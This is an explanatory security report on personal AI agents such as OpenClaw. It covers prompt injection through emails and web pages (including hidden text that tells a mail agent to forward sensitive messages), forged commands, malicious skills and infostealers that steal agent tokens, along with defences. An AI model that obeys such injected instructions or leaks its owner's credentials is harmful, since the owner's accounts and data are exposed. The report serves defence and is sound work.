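# Security risks of personal AI agents with broad access to a user's computer: stolen tokens, forged commands and malware already on the device

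## What a personal agent can reach and who might attack it

A personal AI agent is a program that runs with a user's privileges on their computer or phone and uses a large language model to choose what to do next. It opens files, starts other programs, answers mail and acts in whatever online accounts its owner has connected. Unlike a chatbot, which returns text for its reader to act on, a personal agent takes actions itself, often while its owner is away. The term "agent" has no settled definition. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, uses the working definition of a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

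The best-known personal agent is OpenClaw, an open-source project that first appeared in November 2025. *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (Cochran, 2026) calls it the fastest-growing project in the history of GitHub, which hosts its code. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 360,000 GitHub accounts had starred it by May 2026, making it the sixth most-starred project there. Stars are bookmarks, so they measure interest rather than the number of computers running the software. The same paper reports over 100 entries for OpenClaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, five of them critical, though the count partly reflects how many people were looking for flaws.

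The software also changes fast. *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026) reports that version 2.0, released on 30 August 2026, had 933 contributors and contained roughly half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted. Flaws demonstrated in the spring, and protections in place then, may no longer exist.

Suppose a laptop's owner runs an agent built like OpenClaw under an ordinary user account, without administrator rights. The owner has connected the agent to five services: mail, calendar, file storage, chat, and a code host (a site that stores software projects). The agent also holds one key for the company whose language model it uses. It accepts commands that the owner types, speaks, or sends from a phone by chat message. The owner also uses the laptop for everyday browsing and stays logged in to a bank and several shops.

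### How a command becomes an action

Pirch and colleagues trace how an OpenClaw-style agent handles a request. Suppose the owner asks it to find the plumber's invoice in the mail and save it to the tax folder. The *gateway*, the local server that receives commands for the agent, checks whether this sender may talk to the agent. The runtime, the ordinary program code around the model, then assembles a prompt from the request, the agent's standing instructions, relevant memories, the recent conversation and descriptions of the available tools. A tool is a program that the agent can call with defined arguments, for example to search the mail, write a file or run a command in the operating system's shell.

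The runtime sends this prompt to the model, which usually runs on another company's servers, and the model returns text. If that text contains a tool call, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back. Here, the runtime first searches the mail and sends the result to the model, which then returns a second call to save the attachment. This repeats until the model signals that the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit, and the gateway delivers the reply.

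The weak point is the list of messages the model receives, which mixes the owner's request with the plumber's email and the output of the search tool. The model cannot reliably tell which words carry the owner's authority. Pirch and colleagues found this mixing in all four agents they studied. It allows *prompt injection*, in which an agent takes text, images or sound as an instruction although its user did not give it. In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a stranger's email contains hidden text that directs a mail agent to collect sensitive messages and forward them.

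Scheduled jobs, incoming messages and periodic "heartbeat" checks also start the loop when nobody is at the keyboard, so an agent that sorts mail at night will read any hostile mail while the user is away.

The runtime carries out the agent's actions, so a limit built into it can hold even when an attacker has manipulated the model. If a limit is only written in the prompt, later text may override it. One runtime limit is the *approval prompt*, a request for the user's consent before the agent takes an action. OpenClaw's normal setting for a single trusted owner omits this request for shell commands. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes the omission as a deliberate choice for ease of use, not a vulnerability.

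### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's gateway runs continuously and connects to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal, iMessage and a web chat page. By default it listens only on the loopback address, so only programs on the same computer can reach it. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway architecture*, a new device needs the owner's approval before it can connect, though the gateway can automatically approve a direct connection from the same computer. Even then, the gateway requires a password or token in the usual configurations. The owner can also pair other devices as "nodes". A paired phone can give the agent access to its camera, screen recording and location, and a paired Mac can run commands that the gateway sends.

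People who message the agent face a separate check. According to OpenClaw's *Security* page, an unknown sender on most channels gets a pairing code instead of an answer, and group chats must be on an allowlist. A sender who passes this check can use any tool the agent has. The maintainers describe the ordinary failure as "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

Most of what the agent knows and holds sits in one folder, named `.openclaw`, in the owner's home directory. OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs* lists the contents:

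- a configuration file, which may include the gateway's own token;
- login data for the messaging channels;
- a database with access and refresh tokens for connections over *MCP* (Model Context Protocol), a standard way of connecting an agent to outside tools and data;
- a further database for each agent, with the credentials for its language model and transcripts of past sessions, which can contain private messages, file contents and passwords that someone once pasted into the chat.

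The workspace is inside that folder by default, and consists of plain text files that shape how the agent behaves. OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* describes `AGENTS.md`, which holds operating instructions and loads at the start of every session, and `SOUL.md`, which sets persona and limits. Files like these are *instruction files*, which the agent reads at start-up and follows. `MEMORY.md` stores long-term facts and decisions, and a dated file records each day. An attacker who gets a false sentence into one of these files can influence the agent long after the email or web page that carried it is gone.

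The workspace can also hold skills, which are written descriptions of how to do a task with the available tools and may include their own programs. When Pirch and colleagues wrote, marketplaces offered over a million skills. Their paper cites VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, which reported finding hundreds of malicious ones in February 2026. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (Wang, Ba and colleagues, 2026) cites the networking company Cisco, which found at least one vulnerability in 26% of about 31,000 public skills. A vulnerability may be an honest mistake, so Cisco's figure does not measure how many skills have hostile authors.

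OpenClaw's maintainers treat anyone who can modify the folder as a trusted operator, so the software does not try to defend itself against a person or program with that ability.

### Where the agent's privileges come from

A personal agent gets its broadest access by default, without anyone consciously granting it. On Windows, macOS and Linux, a program that a user starts normally runs as that user, and it can read and change most of the files that the user can. The example agent can therefore open the owner's tax folder, and also the folder where the owner keeps private keys for logging in to servers.

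Operating systems add a second layer for some sensitive functions. On phones and on macOS, an app needs the owner's permission to use the microphone, camera or location. macOS also requires permission before a program can record the screen or control other programs. These permissions apply to an app rather than a single task. If an owner grants an app microphone access to dictate one message, the app keeps that access until someone switches it off. On a Mac, a program started from the terminal generally uses the terminal's permissions, which may be broader than the owner remembers.

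Browser sessions are a third source. After a login, the website gives the browser a *session cookie*, which the browser sends with every later request to prove that the user has logged in. An agent that controls the browser therefore needs no password for sites where the user is logged in, such as the bank on the example laptop. OpenClaw's *Browser control risks* says that an agent attached to the owner's existing Chrome session "can act as you" in whatever that profile can reach.

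OpenClaw uses a separate, empty browser profile by default, but its documentation also describes two ways to connect to the owner's real profile. The first uses Chrome's debugging connection, and someone must be at the computer to accept Chrome's consent prompt. The second uses a browser extension and shows no such prompt, which removes the only point at which a person at the desk would notice the connection. OpenClaw recommends the extension for owners who are away and send commands from a phone. The extension can reach either a selected group of tabs or every ordinary tab in the profile, and the setup for a new personal browser recommends access to every ordinary tab.

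An agent can expose data just by viewing a page, even if it never clicks. Anthropic warns that Claude in Chrome, its browser agent, takes screenshots of the tabs it works in and that anything visible there becomes part of the conversation. The company suggests using a separate profile without access to sensitive accounts.

### Connecting a mail account

Mail, calendar and the other online services sit on servers where the owner's laptop account counts for nothing. The agent needs separate permission there. The usual way to give it is OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without handing over a password. On the example laptop the steps are these:

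1. The owner clicks a button to connect mail, and the agent opens the browser at the mail provider's own site. Along with the request go the agent's public identifier, the actions it wants to perform, and a one-way fingerprint of a random secret that the agent has just generated.
2. The owner logs in and sees a consent page with the name of the program and the list of actions. The password goes only to the provider.
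3. The owner approves. The provider sends the browser back to an address where the agent is listening, with a one-time code that soon expires.
4. The agent sends the code and the original secret directly to the provider. The provider checks the secret against the fingerprint, so another program that intercepted only the code cannot use it. It then returns an access token and, usually, a refresh token.
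5. The agent attaches the access token to each request for mail. When the token expires, the agent exchanges the refresh token for a new one, and the owner sees nothing.

Afterwards the owner still has the password, and can withdraw consent in the provider's settings. The provider has the mail and a record of what this program may do. The agent has both tokens. The company that runs the language model has neither, but it receives whatever mail text the runtime puts into a prompt. (Some vendors route such connections through their own servers. The refresh token then sits with the vendor, and a thief on the laptop will not find it there.)

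The list of actions a token allows is its *scope*. A scope might cover reading mail but not sending it. The owner sees the list once, on the consent page, and the refresh token may keep working with that scope for months.

| Credential | What it does | Usual lifetime | On the example laptop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access token | Lets its holder use a service on the user's behalf | Minutes to hours | One for each of five services |
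| Refresh token | Obtains new access tokens | Weeks to months, or until someone revokes it | One for each of five services |
| Session cookie | Proves to a website that the user has logged in | Hours to months, as the site chooses | One or more for every site where the owner is logged in |
| API key | Identifies and bills a program that calls a service | Until someone revokes it | One, for the language model |

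All of these are usually *bearer credentials*, which work for whoever holds them. A copy works just as well on a stranger's computer. *Device binding* addresses this by tying a token to a cryptographic key on one device, so a copied token fails elsewhere.

The example agent thus holds eleven secrets for outside services, besides the gateway's own token and the cookies in any browser profile it can control. The Frontier Model Forum identifies three capabilities that together sharply raise the risk of an attacker obtaining private data: access to that data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The mail connection alone can provide all three, since an inbox contains private data, anyone can write to it, and the agent may have permission to send mail. Withholding that permission removes one way to send data out, but an agent with a shell and an internet connection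 has others.

### Six positions for an attacker

Researchers have mostly looked at attackers who reach the agent from outside. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by point of entry: messaging channels, content such as web pages and documents, skills, and devices that impersonate a legitimate node. On shared installations, other users are also potential attackers. Pirch and colleagues assume an attacker who works through messages or other material the agent processes, and explicitly rule out direct access to the computer or its files. That boundary is sensible for testing agent software but too narrow for a laptop's owner, who may also face malicious browser extensions, people with physical access to the laptop, and malware installed by mistake.

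| Position | What the attacker can do at the outset | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Author of content the agent reads | Put chosen words into an email, web page, shared document or chat message | Any access to the laptop or its tokens; the model must take the words as an instruction |
| Website the user visits | Run code in a browser tab and try to contact other addresses, including programs on the laptop | The user's files, and the cookies of other sites |
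| Another browser extension | Read and alter pages on the sites its permissions cover, often all of them, and click or type there | Free access to files and programs outside the browser |
| Person or loudspeaker nearby | Produce sound that the laptop's microphone picks up | The screen, the keyboard and all stored data |
| Thief of an account | Log in to one of the owner's online accounts, read it and send messages from it | The laptop itself, unless the agent obeys messages from that account |
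| Same-user malware | Read and change most of the owner's files, start programs and contact any server | Administrator rights, and functions that the operating system guards with separate permissions |

*Same-user malware* is malicious software that runs with the same privileges as the user. It is most often used for theft. An *infostealer* copies passwords, cookies, tokens and chosen files and sends them to criminals, and it can search the agent's folder too. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, rated this risk critical in its analysis of an earlier version of OpenClaw, which kept its tokens and keys in unencrypted files.

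An attacker can move between rows. Someone who writes a malicious skill starts in the first row, because the skill's text is content the agent reads. If the skill also includes a program and the agent runs it, the attacker now has same-user malware on the laptop. Wang and colleagues cite a report by Oasis Security that a malicious web page could take over a locally running OpenClaw agent during ordinary browsing, without a plugin or any explicit action by the user.

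An attacker can hide instructions in material the agent reads, or can send a *forged command*, an input that reaches the agent as if the user had typed, clicked or spoken it. The two attacks need different defences. Software that labels incoming email as untrusted may help against an instruction hidden in a plumber's invoice. It does nothing about a sentence played through a loudspeaker that the agent accepts as the user's voice, or a chat message that a thief sends from the user's real account. Even a perfect check of the sending account would not catch the thief, because the message does come from the user's account.

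OpenClaw's accepted bug reports are a poor guide to the first row. The maintainers normally close a report that shows only prompt injection, unless the attack also gets past a login check, a policy or a sandbox (a restricted environment for running programs). They assume that an attacker can manipulate the model, and they try to limit the damage. This approach is defensible, but an installation with no known vulnerabilities may still follow instructions in a stranger's email.

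How much the agent matters also depends on what the attacker could do without it. The *added gain* is what an attacker obtains only because an agent is installed. Someone who has stolen the owner's mail password can read the mail with or without an agent. If the agent also takes orders by email, the thief may reach the files on the laptop too, and only the access to those files is added gain. For a stranger who can only send an email, nearly everything obtained through the agent is added gain. Added gain is hardest to determine for malware running under the owner's account, which can already read so much that many security engineers regard the computer as lost with or without an agent.

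Malware with administrator rights is the worst case. It can read every user's files, alter the operating system and switch off protective software, so it can defeat most barriers that exist only on that machine, including a separate user account for the agent. It cannot override limits that outside services enforce, such as a token scope that excludes sending mail, a spending cap on the API key, or the provider's revocation of the token.

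## Finding and protecting the credentials stored on the computer

Owners cannot protect or revoke credentials they don't know about, so the first step is an inventory. Writing for Gen Digital, which owns Norton and Avast, Rubín recommends listing every agent in use and finding out where each one keeps its credentials, conversations, project records and MCP settings (*Infostealers Have Found a New Target*, 2026).

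### Taking the inventory

1. List every agent on the computer, including coding assistants and any that the owner has stopped using. Removing a program often leaves its data folder behind. OpenClaw was once called Clawdbot, so an early user may still have a `.clawdbot` folder with working keys in it.
2. Look up where each agent stores its data, then check the disk. Anthropic's *Authentication* gives the locations for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user with separate work and personal accounts may have two configuration folders, each with its own login.
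3. Open the MCP settings. Besides a server's address they may contain an API key or a login header, which someone typed in months ago to get a connection working.
4. Search outside the agent's folder. Keys also sit in environment variables (settings that the operating system passes to a program when it starts) and in `.env` files, which hold such settings as plain text. Backups and synced folders may hold further copies.
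5. Check transcripts, logs and memory files for passwords and private material. OpenClaw masks secrets in its logs and transcripts automatically, but pasted ones can remain. Its `sandboxes` folder can also accumulate copies of files the agent worked on.

The computer's owner records three things about each credential. The *owner* entry names the account the credential acts for and whoever can cancel it, who may be an administrator for a work account. The *scope* entry should come from the provider's page of connected apps, not from memory. The *storage* entry gives the secret's location and whether it is in plain text, encrypted or in a keychain. The inventory leaves out the secret because including it would give attackers another file to steal.

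On the example laptop, with typical scopes filled in, the result might look like this:

| Item | Owner, and who can cancel it | Scope | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail tokens | Personal account; mail provider | Read and sort mail, no sending | `state/openclaw.sqlite`, a database file |
| Calendar, file storage and chat tokens | Personal accounts; each provider | Read and write | Same database |
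| Code host tokens | Work account; employer's administrator | Read and write every project | Same database |
| Language model key | Personal account; model company | Any paid request | The agent's own database |
| Gateway token | The laptop; the owner, by replacing it | Send commands to the agent | `openclaw.json`, plain text |
| Device key | The paired device; the owner, by unpairing it | Connect as a trusted device | `device.json`, plain text in February 2026 |
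| Transcripts | The owner, by deleting them | Anything the agent has read or written | The agent's own database, with older copies under `sessions` |
| Memory and instruction files | The owner, by editing them | Private facts; future behaviour | Plain text in the workspace |
| Cookies in the owner's Chrome profile | Personal accounts; each website | Whatever a logged-in user can do | Chrome's encrypted cookie database |

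The eleven secrets for outside services fill only the first four rows. The code host row is the most likely to surprise the owner, because malware on a personal laptop would also expose an employer's projects.

### How infostealers choose what to take

An infostealer usually gets onto a computer because someone runs it, either thinking it is a game or an installer or following the instructions in a fake "prove you are human" check.

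Many infostealers then download a list of collection rules from a server their operator controls. According to Rubín, a rule can specify a folder, file name, extension or database, along with how deep to search and how large a file to accept. The malware copies whatever matches and sends it off as an archive.

When a new agent becomes popular, the operator finds out where it keeps its data and adds that path to the list. Infected computers can pick up the new rule without a new version of the malware. Rubín cautions that not every infostealer works this way, and that some products' files need special decryption. But if an agent keeps readable tokens in a folder with the same name on every computer, the operator can target them by adding one line to the list. An agent's absence from today's lists is therefore weak evidence that it will be safe next month.

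Moving the folder somewhere unusual would protect it only from malware that searches specific paths. According to Okta, which sells login software, newer variants also search for text in the format of Anthropic's and OpenAI's API keys, which moving the folder would not prevent.

### The first known theft of an OpenClaw folder

In February 2026 Hudson Rock, a company that tracks infostealer infections, reported that malware had stolen the contents of a victim's OpenClaw folder. The company's chief technology officer told The Hacker News that the malware was probably a variant of Vidar, which criminals have been able to buy since 2018. Hudson Rock describes three groups of stolen files.

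`openclaw.json` contained the victim's email address, the location of the workspace and the gateway token. An attacker who has the token and can reach the gateway can send the agent commands as if from an approved program. The malware could reach the gateway because it was already on the same computer, but a thief elsewhere could do so only if the owner had opened the gateway to the network.

`device.json` contained a private key that the device uses to prove its identity when it pairs with the gateway. Anyone who has the key can sign messages as that device. Hudson Rock considers this perhaps the most severe loss and suggests the key could open encrypted logs and paired cloud services. It reports no case of anyone using the key this way.

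The remaining files were `soul.md`, `AGENTS.md` and `MEMORY.md`. They give no access to any account, but a thief can learn a great deal about the victim from them. Hudson Rock thinks the memory files probably held daily logs, private messages and calendar entries. This is a reasonable guess based on an instruction in `soul.md` for the agent to be bold about reading and organising.

The malware had no component written for OpenClaw. It took the files in a general sweep for sensitive file types and folder names, and Hudson Rock concludes that the thief got the agent's data by accident. However, Hudson Rock also gives `.openclaw` as an example of the folder names the sweep looked for. If that name was really on the list, someone had added it, so the theft may not have been entirely accidental.

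Other criminals were already targeting OpenClaw's keys. Auth0's *OpenClaw's Credential Problem Is Not a Secrets Problem* describes ClawHavoc, a campaign in early 2026 that placed malicious skills in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public skill registry. Researchers first found 341, and the count later passed 800, about a fifth of the registry. The malicious skills mainly went after the plain-text `.env` file in the old `.clawdbot` folder, where any skill could read every key.

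### From accident to routine

By the autumn, several infostealers had explicit rules for collecting data from AI tools. In May 2026, Vincent and Rousseau described in *Fake Claude Code, Real Malware* a campaign that used 88 web domains to imitate Claude Code and other developer tools. They call its malware the first built to steal API keys from coding assistants such as Cline and Continue. Rubín's September survey of collection rules found the practice in many more families. It also reports that another infostealer adds AI agent data "almost every day".

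| Infostealer | AI tools it targets | What Gen Digital observed |
|---|---|---|
| Amatera | Cline, Continue | With Remus, detections among tens of thousands of protected Windows users in three months |
| Remus | Claude, Cursor, OpenCode | As above; the two groups of users may overlap |
| CallbackBeaver | Cursor, Claude | Over 5,000 samples in 30 days |
| Djinn | Claude, Codex, Gemini, Cline, OpenCode, Kilo | Runs on macOS |
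| BeeStealer, STG, HydraStealer, APEX, Otter | AI agent data | Less common |

A detection means that Gen's software recognised the malware on a customer's computer, and in many cases the software will have blocked it before it took anything. A sample is a distinct copy of the malware's program file. Criminals constantly produce new copies to evade detection, so 5,000 samples could mean many victims or few. Gen detected infostealers on the computers of more than 3.3 million protected users in the first half of 2026, and over 500,000 in each month. That total covers every infostealer family, most of which are not known to target agents, but it is a guide to how many computers infostealers reach and so how widely a new rule could spread.

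Rubín's findings also mainly concern coding agents. They show that criminals want this kind of file, but they do not measure thefts from OpenClaw or other general-purpose personal agents.

Early versions of Aoki, an infostealer that researchers first saw in 2026, took browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and password managers, but did not target AI tools. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) summarises the security company Symantec's 15 October analysis of the newest version. This version takes Claude Code's `.claude.json` file, the cookies of the Claude and ChatGPT desktop apps, and the configuration and `.env` files of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It also collects tokens for GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Gemini, JetBrains AI Assistant and Kiro. Eight days later, *Alerte, un nouvel infostealer s'intéresse grandement à vos comptes et sessions Claude* (Boero,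 2026) reported that the security company Check Point had found an infostealer called Aokigahara with similar targets. Given the names, the two may be the same malware, but nobody has established that.

Symantec infers from Aoki's targets that criminals now value AI credentials as highly as payment cards, although a target list shows only that criminals want the credentials, not how much they would pay for them. The motive is clear enough, since a thief can resell a stolen key or run up usage on the victim's account. PYMNTS's *Hackers Target Claude Accounts With Malware That Steals Login Sessions* mentions cases of apparent misuse that Anthropic has identified.

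Criminals also steal these credentials through software that developers install. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (8 September 2026) covers a criminal group that Google labels UNC6780. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* reports that the group plants malicious code in open-source packages, collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals. The group has also published altered copies of MCP servers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). The group's malware, Dustmaker, puts files in project folders such as `.claude` and `.cursor`, where a developer is likely to mistake them for normal clutter. An inventory should therefore list unexplained files as well as forgotten credentials.

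AI credentials are still a small part of what infostealers take. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* (2026) reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) credentials made up 46% of the stolen secrets in one large collection, and AI platform credentials about 5%. The collection probably leans towards developers, since few other people have AWS keys. Even so, moving the agent's tokens without also securing the browser protects only the smaller target.

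### Five ways to store a credential

Malware can copy a credential and use it elsewhere, or use it on the victim's computer without copying it. Better storage mostly prevents copying.

| Storage | What same-user malware can read | What it can still use | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain file | The whole credential | The credential, from any computer | Extra copies in backups and shared projects |
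| Encrypted file with its key beside it | Both files, and so the credential | The credential, from any computer | The thief takes both files |
| Operating-system keychain | Often the credential, once the keychain is unlocked | The agent's connections | The program falls back to a plain file, or the user types the password into a fake prompt |
| App-bound encryption | Only scrambled data, unless the malware gets around the check | Logged-in sessions inside the approved app | Workarounds; other programs' files get no protection |
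| Hardware-held key | Everything except the key | The key's signatures, while the malware runs | The service then issues a token that needs no key |

**Plain files** are a common place to store credentials, even in products from large companies. Claude Code keeps its login in `.credentials.json` on Linux and in a similar file in the user's profile folder on Windows. SecretSpec's *Claude Code Stores OAuth Tokens in Plaintext* describes a check of version 2.1.257 on Linux that found access tokens for MCP connections in `.credentials.json` as readable text. SecretSpec makes a competing tool for storing secrets, but the finding matches Anthropic's description of the file.

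File permissions restrict such a file to the owner's account, and OpenClaw's `doctor` command can tighten them. They keep out other people who use the computer, but not malware, which runs as the owner. OpenClaw also recommends full-disk encryption, which protects the files if someone steals the laptop while it is switched off. Once the owner has logged in, the computer decrypts the files for any program that opens them.

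**Encrypting the file** protects it from malware only if the malware cannot reach the key. Rubín warns that an infostealer may still get the data if the key is stored next to the database, or if the application unlocks it for any program running as the user. Browsers have had this problem for years. According to the security firm Security Arsenal, infostealers read Chrome's cookie database together with the file that holds its key material. Windows adds its own encryption to that key, but has traditionally decrypted it for any program the user runs, so the malware can decrypt the cookies on the victim's computer before sending them. This kind of encryption still offers some protection against accidents, such as a backup that includes the database but not the key.

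**An operating-system keychain** is a protected store for passwords and keys. macOS has Keychain, Windows has Credential Manager, and Linux usually has a Secret Service program. A keychain stops the simplest theft. Grafana's *Keychain credential storage* describes a command-line tool whose configuration file contains only a reference to a keychain entry. A general sweep like the one in the Hudson Rock case would get nothing usable from that file alone.

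The protection is weaker against malware that requests secrets directly from the keychain. On Windows and most Linux desktops, any program running as the user can generally read entries in an unlocked credential store. macOS can restrict an entry to particular programs and prompt the user when another program requests it, but a user who expects such prompts may approve one without thinking. Malware can also use a fake system prompt to collect the login password, then unlock the keychain with it. Microsoft has observed macOS infostealers, including DigitStealer, MacSync and Atomic macOS Stealer, taking secrets from keychains as well as browsers.

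A keychain also stops protecting a login if the program quietly stops using it. Claude Code normally uses the macOS Keychain, but if saving to the Keychain fails, it writes the login to a plain-text file. According to Anthropic, this can happen when someone connects to the Mac remotely while the Keychain is locked. The login stays in the file until the user moves it back. Grafana's tool can also fall back to plain text. Codex lets the user choose a file, the keychain or an automatic setting for storing its MCP tokens, and explicitly choosing the keychain is safer than using the automatic setting. The user should check for a plain-text file after setup and again after any remote session.

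**App-bound encryption**, which Google introduced in Chrome for Windows in 2024, tries to limit decryption to one application. A Windows service, running with higher privileges than the user, controls the key and checks that a request comes from Chrome before it helps to decrypt anything, so an ordinary program running as the user is refused. Okta notes that infostealer developers quickly found workarounds, but they now have to do more than copy two files, and the extra steps give security software something to detect.

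Malware can also avoid decryption by operating the browser. The Hacker News' *AmnesiaStealer Hijacks Chromium Sessions to Give Attackers Live Browser Control on macOS* (2026) describes malware that gives an attacker live control through the browser's debugging connection. The attacker's requests to websites come from the victim's browser and computer, so protecting the cookie file does not stop the attack. Chrome's app-bound encryption also covers only Chrome's data, so it does not protect an agent's token database.

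**Storing a key in hardware** protects it best against copying. Most recent laptops have a security chip, such as the TPM in Windows computers or the Secure Enclave in Macs. The chip can create a private key and sign messages with it, but does not release the key. If the device key in the Hudson Rock case had been in such a chip, the thief could not have taken it by copying `device.json`.

Malware on the laptop can still request a signature from the chip, just as the agent does. Some chips can require a fingerprint or PIN for each use, but that is impractical for an agent that works at night. A hardware key also gives little protection if the service checks it only at login and then issues an ordinary bearer token, because a thief can steal the token instead. Where the service supports it, device binding prevents a stolen token from being used on another machine.

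With any of these methods, the agent needs the usable token in memory when it connects to a service. Dustmaker exploits this on GitHub's build servers by extracting tokens from the memory of running programs.

### What to change on the example laptop

The gateway token is the easiest secret to move out of OpenClaw's configuration file, which can hold a reference in its place. OpenClaw offers the same option for keys during setup. The reference can point to an environment variable, another file or a command that fetches the secret. Pointing it at a second plain file in the same folder adds almost no protection, and programs that the agent starts can often read the agent's environment variables. A command that fetches the secret from a keychain or password manager is better, because a copied folder then contains only the reference.

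The ten access and refresh tokens are harder to protect, because an infostealer can copy the database file that holds them. Moving credentials to a new location protects them from an infostealer that has only the old path, but only until its operator adds the new one. OpenClaw, for example, used to keep its model logins in a text file called `auth-profiles.json`, according to *Credentials & Secrets*, an unofficial guide from February 2026, but current versions keep them in a database.

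The owner can protect these tokens more effectively by storing less. If the agent rarely uses the code host, disconnecting it removes two tokens and takes the employer's projects off the list. OpenClaw suggests deleting old transcripts and logs that nobody needs. If a password turns up in a transcript, the owner should delete the text and change the password, since an old backup may still contain the password.

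## Limiting what a stolen token can do

A thief can copy even a well-stored credential, so the owner also needs limits that still apply afterward. Most of these are settings at the service that issued the credential.

### Why a stolen session needs no password

A website checks the password and second factor only at login, then accepts the session cookie instead. A thief who loads a copied cookie into another browser can continue the victim's session without a password or code. Zorz (2026), in *Vercel ties login sessions to devices, rolls out AI security reviews*, calls this a "pass-the-cookie" attack. The other bearer credentials have the same weakness.

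Stronger logins don't limit what a stolen token can do. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key, which protects people from fake login pages, but the website still issues a cookie after login, and that cookie can be stolen. Programs also still receive tokens after a user logs in with a passkey. Search Engine Land's *Google makes passkeys mandatory for Google Ads API users* reports that Google now requires a passkey from users who create new refresh tokens for the API, but the change does not affect existing refresh tokens.

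According to Engadget's *Anthropic automatically signs out Claude users to protect them from hackers*, Anthropic told some customers by email that infostealers had copied Claude session cookies from their computers. The thieves had used up the customers' usage limits and made unauthorised charges. Anthropic ended the stolen sessions, deleted the saved payment cards and refunded the charges. It named six malware families, including Vidar and Lumma, none of which was built to target Claude.

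### One free dump of stolen data

Criminals call the data that an infostealer took from one computer a "log". They sell logs in bulk and give some away to attract subscribers. On 2 August 2026 a Telegram channel released a free batch of 7 gigabytes, from 5,871 infected computers in 162 countries. Okta searched it for credentials to AI services and published the results in September. These are the five providers with the most session tokens, plus the coding tool Cursor:

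| Provider | Unique tokens | Not yet expired on 2 August | Share unexpired | Computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 9,829 | 9,213 | 94% | 4,144 |
| Microsoft | 2,491 | 1,763 | 71% | 1,753 |
| Anthropic | 561 | 164 | 29% | 404 |
| Amazon | 349 | 254 | 73% | 245 |
| Gamma | 160 | 131 | 82% | 154 |
| Cursor | 32 | 16 | 50% | 26 |

Google, Microsoft and Amazon each use one login for all their services, so a Google token in Okta's data may open the victim's mail as well as Gemini. Okta concludes that most of the infected machines held AI-related session tokens, which is true only if every Google login counts as AI-related. Anthropic tokens were on 7% of the machines. In a separate count, Okta found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI. A thief can replay such a token without decrypting it.

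The dump also contained 24 API keys that still worked, for Google Gemini, OpenAI, Groq and OpenRouter, or only about one for every 245 computers. An API key like the one on the example laptop works until someone revokes it, and the key's owner pays for whatever the thief does with it.

Some tokens can expose personal information even after they expire. Okta found 44,791 tokens in a common format called JWT (JSON Web Token), which anyone can read without a key. Of these, 17.7% contained personal information such as a name, email address or phone number, which a criminal can use to write a convincing phishing message.

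An unexpired token may no longer work, because the victim may have logged out or the service may have ended the session, and neither would change the stolen copy. Okta compared expiry dates and did not try to log in with the tokens, so 9,213 is the number of Google tokens that might have worked that day. The dump is also a free sample, and its sellers may have removed the most valuable accounts first. If so, a fresh paid log would contain more live sessions. One dump also can't show how often agent users in general have their tokens stolen, or whether anybody used the ones in it. The gap between Google's 94% and Anthropic's 29% may come from different session lengths, differences in when the malware collected the tokens, or both.

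### The resale market

Few thieves want to use a stolen AI account themselves. Okta describes sellers who specialise in session tokens for AI services, and software that searches huge collections of logs for those tokens. Buyers use browsers built to load the stolen session, and proxies that make their connection appear to come from near the victim.

Engadget reports that Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, has traced hijacked accounts to services called "transfer stations", which pool stolen credentials and resell access to AI models well below the retail price. The buyers may not know that the credentials were stolen. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike has described a similar trade in credentials for Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini.

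Victims can lose a lot of money. Okta cites three recent cases: an organisation that lost nearly $1 million, a software architect who received a $25,000 bill, and an AI testing organisation that lost $600,000 in credits through a stolen API key. These cases made the news, so they are a poor guide to the typical loss.

Resale also takes time, because a log may be resold several times before anyone uses the tokens in it. A token that expires quickly is therefore worth little in this market, though a thief who targets a particular person and acts within minutes can still use it.

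### Scope

A token's scope limits what anyone can do with it, wherever they are. If the mail token on the example laptop permits reading and sorting but not sending, a thief in another country cannot use it to send mail, and neither can malware on the laptop or an agent that has followed a hidden instruction, whereas few of the other limits work against all three.

Read-only access to a mailbox is still dangerous because many websites send password-reset links and login codes by email. Someone who can read the owner's mail may be able to take over other accounts. If the agent only needs invoices, the owner could forward those to a second mailbox and connect the agent to that one instead. For the code host, a token that covers one project is much safer than the current one, which can change every project the employer has.

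Scope can also restrict where a token works. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that since June 2025 the MCP standard has required each token to be issued for one specific server. A malicious tool server that receives such a token cannot use it at another server that checks this restriction.

Session cookies have no comparable setting and normally permit whatever the logged-in user can do, so a scoped connection is safer than letting the agent use the owner's browser session. A scoped connection is often safer than an API key too. Okta recommends OAuth over plain keys because OAuth supports both scopes and short-lived tokens.

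### Lifetime

How much a short lifetime helps depends on how quickly the thief acts. Suppose a service issues a token with a fixed lifetime L, malware copies it at a random moment during that lifetime, and the thief first tries it after a delay D. The copy still works only if the theft happened before the last D of the token's life. The share of stolen tokens that are still valid is therefore:

share still valid = max(0, 1 − D/L)

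With 30-day tokens and a seven-day delay, the share still valid is 1 − 7/30, or 77%. The last column below gives the average time left on the tokens that are still valid, (L − D)/2.

| Lifetime | Valid after 10 minutes | Valid after 7 days | Average time left after 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 83% | 0% | None |
| 30 days | Over 99% | 77% | 11.5 days |
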